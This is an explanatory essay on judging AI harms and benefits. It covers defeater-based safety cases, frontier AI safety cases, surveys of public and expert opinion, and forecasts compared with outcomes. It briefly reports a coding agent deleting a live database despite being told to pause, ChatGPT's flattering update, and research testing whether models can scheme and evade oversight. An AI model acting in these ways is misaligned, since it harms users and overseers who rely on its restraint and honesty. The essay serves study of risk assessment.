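Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, has the writer of a safety case search systematically for defeaters. She records each defeater and the response to it, and the response may have defeaters of its own. She can also write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. A countercase applies the idea of considering the opposite to the whole safety case.

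Here is how the clinic might deal with one defeater:

1. The manager claims that doctors correct at least 95% of drafts that leave out urgent advice. Her evidence is that they corrected 38 of 40 in the trial.
2. A nurse objects that the trial took place in the morning and that the doctors knew about it, so they probably read more carefully than usual. This is an undermining defeater.
3. The manager could reply that doctors are always careful, but that would only repeat the claim. Instead she plants 60 more unsafe drafts during evening sessions, without announcing it, and has the nurse hold back the replies. The doctors correct 45 of them, or 75%.
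4. The defeater stands, and the manager has to withdraw the sub-claim. If doctors use 14 unsafe drafts a week, as in the rough calculation for the clinic, they would overlook three or four a week instead of fewer than one.
5. The clinic stops the tool from drafting replies to chemotherapy patients. The manager writes a narrower sub-claim, that no patient having chemotherapy receives a drafted reply.
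6. The receptionist points out that some patients have chemotherapy at another hospital, and the clinic's records may not show it. This is a rebutting defeater. The clinic starts asking patients about treatment elsewhere, but some will forget to answer, so the manager records a remaining risk.

The 75% still applies to everyone else, including a patient who mentions chest pain at the end of a question about a prescription. Unless the manager finds another safeguard for these patients, she should conclude that the top claim is unsupported. Stopping after the first trial would have made the document simpler but left the tool more dangerous.

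### Defeaters in practice

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters against confirmation bias in real systems. It is harder to tell how common this is. When researchers collected published safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), they often found partial cases that did not mention defeaters, and they ended up with six arguments, some written by their own team. Engineers may have raised doubts but left them out of the published version.

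Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, call current ways of recording defeaters largely ad hoc. They reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card on which the writer states who raised a doubt and why, where it applies, how the team responded, and what risk remains. In one of their examples, unexpected turbulence higher up is a defeater for the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The card also keeps rejected doubts so that later readers can reconsider them when the drone or the weather changes. Gohar and colleagues have applied the card to two systems but have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether it would help people find more defeaters or only record them more clearly.

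### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to the most advanced AI systems in earnest in 2024. That March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four arguments that a developer might make. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one. If AI becomes much more powerful, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

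Starting from the conclusion can weaken the testing behind an argument from inability. To advertise a model's skill at biology, a developer will try many prompts and tools until the model succeeds, but a developer who wants to show that it cannot help with a biological weapon has less reason to keep trying after the first few failures. The obvious defeater is that the testers gave up too soon, and the way to remove it is to have someone who expects the model to succeed run the test. The argument also no longer holds when a more capable model arrives.

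In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published an argument of this kind about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer would not accept. They tested whether models could evade oversight and reason about their own situation, because a model that is bad at both should struggle to do serious harm by scheming.

The search for hazards is less developed. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers and researchers had made comparatively little use of established hazard analysis for frontier AI, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. In June 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied such methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* and found dangerous scenarios that current frameworks did not address.

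Researchers have more recently asked whether the people who approve a safety case understand it. A good case used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood the system. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warned in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is changing, because developers are under pressure to release systems quickly and AI can now generate coherent documents that nobody involved really understands.

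Their proposed method, which builds on Assurance 2.0, has two parts. The first is a written justification that the available understanding is adequate. Its writers check that the safety argument is coherent, supported by evidence, and consistent with what outsiders know. They also look for simplifications and ask whether each is true enough for the decision. At the clinic, one simplification would be that all doctors check drafts equally well.

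The second part is a statement in which the person making the decision claims to understand enough to make it and has to support that claim. This person should be able to explain the system and the safety argument, reason about them, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge weak points, and revise the conclusion. The statement also covers what the person does not understand and whether it matters. Unease counts as a reason to look for a defeater. The clinic's manager might have to predict, without notes, what would happen to the safety case if the vendor replaced the model. If she could not, her signature would be weak evidence that she understood enough to decide, however good the document was.

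Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They also applied it to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the robotics example, searching for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. But they played the roles themselves, and nobody has yet taken the tests they designed to check a decision-maker's understanding. The trial therefore shows that people can apply the method, but not that it improves decisions.

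They also found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which they could include in a case for their own use of it, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. The clinic can test how well its doctors check drafts, but the manager would have to list as assumptions much of what the vendor told her about the model that writes them.

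## Surveys of expectations and forecasts checked against outcomes

Everyone who assesses an AI system starts with expectations about AI, and surveys show that these vary widely between groups. Surveys can't show whose expectations are right. To find that out, researchers have to compare past predictions with what happened, and most predictions old enough to check are about things other than AI.

### Who expects benefits and who expects harms

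Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The size of the gap depends on the wording, since 37% of Pew's respondents chose a middle option.

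Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This is weaker evidence about expected benefits and harms, because someone could expect AI to do great good and still want more time to prepare for it.

Negativity bias might explain some of this pessimism, but not why opinions change so quickly. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, attitudes had improved for two years before the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in one year.

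Surveys can make the world look hopeful or fearful about AI, depending on which question they ask. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, though *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them.

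Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness about AI worldwide, often in the same people. A survey question that makes people choose one or the other hides this overlap.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are kinder to familiar tools than to AI in general. If they are, they should worry less about uses close to home. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were divided about AI's effect on health care but more negative about its effect on education and their daily lives. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reports that more people worry about employment overall than about their own livelihoods. However, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to affect them negatively than positively, even though chatbot use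 had risen substantially since 2024. None of these questions was about a particular product, so they don't show what patients would think of the clinic's drafting tool.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than the public is. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences.

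| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
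| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public differ most on broad questions and agree closely about inaccurate information and bias. The experts were sometimes more pessimistic. For example, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Their optimism about AI in general therefore can't be due simply to ignorance of its harms. They may give the harms less weight, or know of more benefits.

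Incentives probably make the experts more optimistic, since they may build AI or profit from it, but their optimism may also come from knowing more about AI or from having liked it before they chose to work on it. The experts also disagreed among themselves. 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. And 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. McClain and colleagues did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the figures describe only the experts who replied.

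The survey shows that experts are more optimistic than the public about how AI will turn out over the next 20 years. It can't show which group is right, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

### Attitudes and stories

People's attitudes toward AI reflect how they weigh the good against the bad more than which benefits and harms come to mind. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" may have a detailed harm in mind or only a vague unease, and an enthusiast may be able to describe a dozen ways AI could hurt people.

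Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked people for specifics. They recruited 295 Americans through an online platform, choosing equal numbers from several ethnic and age groups. The survey took about 25 minutes and had four parts:

1. Participants read about a system much like today's chatbots and a more capable one from five to ten years in the future. They listed tasks that each could help with, then chose the task that AI would change most.
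2. They described the benefits of using AI for this task, the harms if somebody misused it, and the harms if it worked badly. They also rated the size of each.
3. They imagined that nobody ever developed this use, and described the harms and benefits of going without it.
4. They decided whether developers should go ahead.

In the end, 83% of respondents wanted the use they had chosen to go ahead, but almost all of them could name a harm when asked. Only 1.7% of answers about misuse and 3.7% of answers about poor performance amounted to saying there would be no harm.

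Participants found it harder to name what the world would lose without the application. In 16.6% of the answers about the harms of not developing it, participants said there would be none. Mun and colleagues suggest that such harms may often not exist, or may be harder to imagine than those of development. One participant said that if nobody develops something, "we won't know what we are missing out on". This fits the argument that regulators overlook people who would have benefited from a drug. But some participants may have thought carefully and decided that life without the application would be fine.

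Ratings of the harms of going without an application were also the best predictor of whether people thought developers should go ahead with it, with higher ratings predicting more support. Ratings of the harms from misuse and failure were more weakly related to support, and that relationship could have been due to chance. Participants apparently could describe a harm without basing their decision on it. However, the survey measured everything at once, so people may have decided first and adjusted their ratings to match.

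*Particip-AI* shows what harms people can come up with when asked, but not what would occur to them unprompted. Participants also answered questions about benefits before harms, with one question about the benefits of development and two about the harms. Naming a harm is also easier than describing how it would happen. One participant wrote only that "It will lead to theft", without explaining who would steal what or how AI would help. Similarly, the clinic's manager could write that the drafting tool might cause illness without coming any closer to thinking of the chemotherapy patient.

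### Public projects

Governments have forecast the costs and benefits of roads and dams for decades, so these forecasts provide a much better record than AI forecasts do. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects. On average, the projects cost more and delivered less than planners expected. The paper estimates that typical forecasts overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by about 50% to 200%, depending on the kind of project.

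Suppose planners expect a railway to cost £100 million and bring benefits worth £150 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. If it instead costs £140 million (40% more) and brings benefits worth £100 million (a third less), the ratio falls to about 0.7, and the country would have been better off without the railway. Either error alone would have left the ratio at about 1.

Flyvbjerg and Bester mainly blame psychological biases such as optimism. Planners may also exaggerate on purpose to win approval, and the forecasts alone can't show whether they did.

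Selection could produce some of the same pattern without either, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) point out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Suppose that 90 software tools would each save a clinic 100 hours a year. Because of honest forecasting errors, 30 are forecast to save 70 hours, 30 to save 100 and 30 to save 130. The forecasts are right on average. But if clinics buy only tools forecast to save more than 110 hours, every tool they buy will save 30 hours less than forecast. Nobody will see that 30 other tools would have done better than their forecasts, because no clinic bought them.

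Companies release the AI products that look most promising and cancel others, so disappointing results from released products are weaker evidence of optimistic forecasting than they seem. Comparing forecasts with outcomes for a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, would correct for this selection, but rejected proposals have no outcomes to measure.

Studies of cost overruns on public projects are also an imperfect guide to how well planners foresee harms. An overrun is bad for taxpayers, but it is an error in a figure the planners had at least tried to estimate. The studies don't show whether planners foresaw noise, accidents or people losing their homes.

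### Medical treatments

Medicine offers a closer comparison, because researchers have measured many treatments' benefits and harms in trials. Hoffmann and Del Mar reviewed studies in which people estimated the effects of treatments, tests and screening. Their 2015 review, *Patients' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, covered 35 studies with 27,323 patients, and their 2017 review covered 48 studies with 13,011 clinicians. In the table below, an outcome is one benefit or harm that people estimated, such as the chance that screening prevents a death.

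| Finding | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Most people overestimated the benefit | 22 of 34 outcomes | 7 of 22 outcomes |
| Most people underestimated the harm | 10 of 15 outcomes | 20 of 58 outcomes |

Clinicians also made the opposite errors, but less often. Most of them underestimated the benefit for 2 of the 22 outcomes and overestimated the harm for 3 of the 58. They were less lopsided than patients but still tended to overestimate benefits and underestimate harms. Correct answers were rare in both groups. Most clinicians correctly estimated only 3 of 28 benefits and 9 of 69 harms.

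These reviews are good evidence of an imbalance in judgement. The researchers supplied the benefits and harms, so nobody had to imagine them, and clinicians have little reason to mislead anyone when answering a questionnaire. It is also hard to attribute the imbalance to the selection of projects, because the answers were checked against research on the treatments rather than against promises.

People may still overestimate benefits and underestimate harms partly because they find probabilities difficult in general. If a screening test saves one life per thousand people, and half of those people will eventually have a false alarm, anyone who guesses between those two rates for both outcomes will overestimate the benefit and underestimate the harm. A fairer study would use benefits and harms that are equally common. Researchers may also have chosen treatments they already suspected people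 were mistaken about.

The difference between patients and clinicians is encouraging for the clinic, since training and experience seem to reduce the bias. But doctors learn about treatments from published trials, and nobody had run any on the drafting tool when the manager first considered it.

### Programmers who expected to work faster

The research organisation METR ran one of the few careful tests of a predicted AI benefit. In the trial, published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks on open-source software they knew well and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI tools.

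The table converts the results to the time needed with AI for a task that would take 100 minutes without it.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them time. A clinic that asked its doctors whether the drafting tool was making them faster could get an equally wrong answer. The programmers may have noticed a different, real benefit, since accepting and correcting code can feel less tiring than writing it. The pilots of drafted replies similarly showed less exhaustion but no time saved.

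Outsiders were even more optimistic than the programmers. In the planning-fallacy experiments, by contrast, observers expected more delay than the students doing the work. An outside assessor may therefore correct a builder's optimism about a schedule but be just as optimistic as the builder, or more so, about how useful a fashionable technology will be.

The trial was small, and its uncertainty range for the slowdown ran from about 2% to about 39%. The programmers also knew their software unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. Most importantly, the trial tested tools from early 2025. METR started a second study later that year, and in February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect.

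METR thought the second study probably understated the improvement. Some programmers would no longer take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR's later estimate that AI was nearly doubling the pace of research inside Anthropic is about a different kind of work, at a company with the best available models.

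The forecast of a 24% saving was therefore badly wrong for the tools the programmers were using, but it may have been roughly right, or too low, for tools that arrived a year later. Judging the forecast only by the first trial would suggest that people overestimate AI's benefits, while ignoring its date could suggest that they underestimate them. An assessment should give the expected date of a benefit as well as its expected size.

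### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

People have also overestimated harms from AI. Before the 2024 elections, many experts feared that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) would deceive voters on a large scale. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI and the number of elections.

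Deepfakes were less common in the 2024 elections than many people had feared. In January, New Hampshire voters did receive phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the false information its fact-checkers identified during major elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of their examples were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that people could have made much of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

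Meta has a stake in the first finding, and fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognise. The number of deepfakes also doesn't measure how many votes they changed, since one convincing recording just before a close election could matter more than thousands of obvious jokes. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the more alarming predictions for 2024.

One year's results also don't show what later technology will do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a deepfake that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely claimed that candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after people reported it, and Connolly won. A forecaster who had predicted that such a video would appear and decide the election would have been right only about its appearance.

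### Harms that a warning prevented

Some forecasts of harm turn out wrong because people believe them and take precautions. Within weeks of the fake Biden calls, American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. Meta says its image generator refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of leading American politicians in the month before the election. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but nobody knows how many deceptive pictures would otherwise have circulated. This makes it hard to tell whether the forecasts were too pessimistic or the precautions worked.

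Suppose assessors name 100 possible harms and correctly give each a 20% chance of happening if nobody acts. If their warnings lead organisations to take precautions that halve every risk, about 10 of the harms will occur instead of 20, and the assessors will appear to have overestimated the danger by a factor of two. More effective precautions would make the forecasts look even more mistaken.

Forecasts of benefits have the opposite problem, because people work to make them come true. If the clinic's manager promises that the drafting tool will save an hour a day, she may train the doctors, adjust the software and stop using it for the kinds of message where it doesn't help. A simple comparison of forecasts with outcomes therefore tends to make people look too pessimistic about harms and more accurate about benefits than they were. An analyst who ignored this might conclude that there was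 no imbalance even if assessors had overlooked many harms.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating what they assume others will do. A nurse at the clinic might give a 20% chance that a drafted reply will seriously delay treatment in the first year if nothing changes, and a 4% chance if someone phones every chemotherapy patient who reports a symptom. If the clinic makes those calls, the outcome tests only the second forecast, and nobody can dismiss the first because the patients were safe. To test the first, researchers would need similar clinics that changed nothing.

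Such comparisons were possible after the scare over the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Some countries spent heavily on repairs and others did much less, but few had serious trouble. Critics concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary. Others replied that the less prepared countries depended less on old computers and benefited from software repairs made elsewhere. Differences between clinics would make a comparison of drafting tools similarly ambiguous unless researchers assigned the precautions at random, which would be hard to justify for a precaution against a fatal infection.

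### Harms that assessors missed

Other harms arrive with little warning. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery, and their results looked good. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not fully appreciated how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

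This omission involved more than one stage of the assessment. Researchers already knew that language models could flatter users. The testers noticed something wrong, but the company gave their unease less weight than its measurements. People outside the company seem to have foreseen least well that a person in distress might turn to a flattering model for advice.

The World Internet Conference gives another example. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform then hurriedly separated development databases from the ones customers rely on. The accident sounds obvious now, since an agent with permission to change a database can delete it. That makes it hard to know how many people would have predicted it, and after an accident many people sincerely remember having expected it.

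To show that assessors missed a harm, a researcher needs the assessment they wrote before it occurred. A good study would take a random sample of incidents, find the documents published before each system's release, and ask readers who did not know what had happened to list the harms those documents described. It would also have to count the predicted harms that never occurred, because otherwise a developer could pass the test by naming every harm imaginable.

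Collections of incidents provide a starting point, and some tools already use them to prompt assessors to think of harms. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a large collection from news reports in several languages, including an archive of 674 million articles. Software first searches for words related to AI. A language model then separates articles that describe actual incidents from those that only discuss risks, and further software groups articles about the same event. Zhang and colleagues cite persistent problems with such collections, including uneven coverage, uncertain facts and disagreement about where one incident ends and another begins.

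*RiskNet* counts an event as an incident only if it has an identifiable actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. These rules help software avoid counting the same event twice, but they exclude harms without a clear beginning, such as a doctor gradually ceasing to read drafts to the end. The news sources include nearly three million negative articles about AI that the researchers bought from a commercial supplier, but no corresponding collection of good news. *RiskNet* can therefore reveal harms that assessors missed but not benefits that they missed.

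Many incidents are never added to any collection of incident reports. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The woman at the clinic who waited until morning may never learn that software drafted the reply she received. Her doctor may remember only a busy evening, and the hospital will record the case as an infection.

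Missing reports can make a correct forecast look exaggerated. If assessors predict 20 serious delays a year across a group of clinics, and 20 happen but only four are reported, the assessors will appear to have overestimated the danger fivefold. The clinics could get a better estimate by randomly sampling old drafted replies and checking what happened to the patients, including those who never complained.
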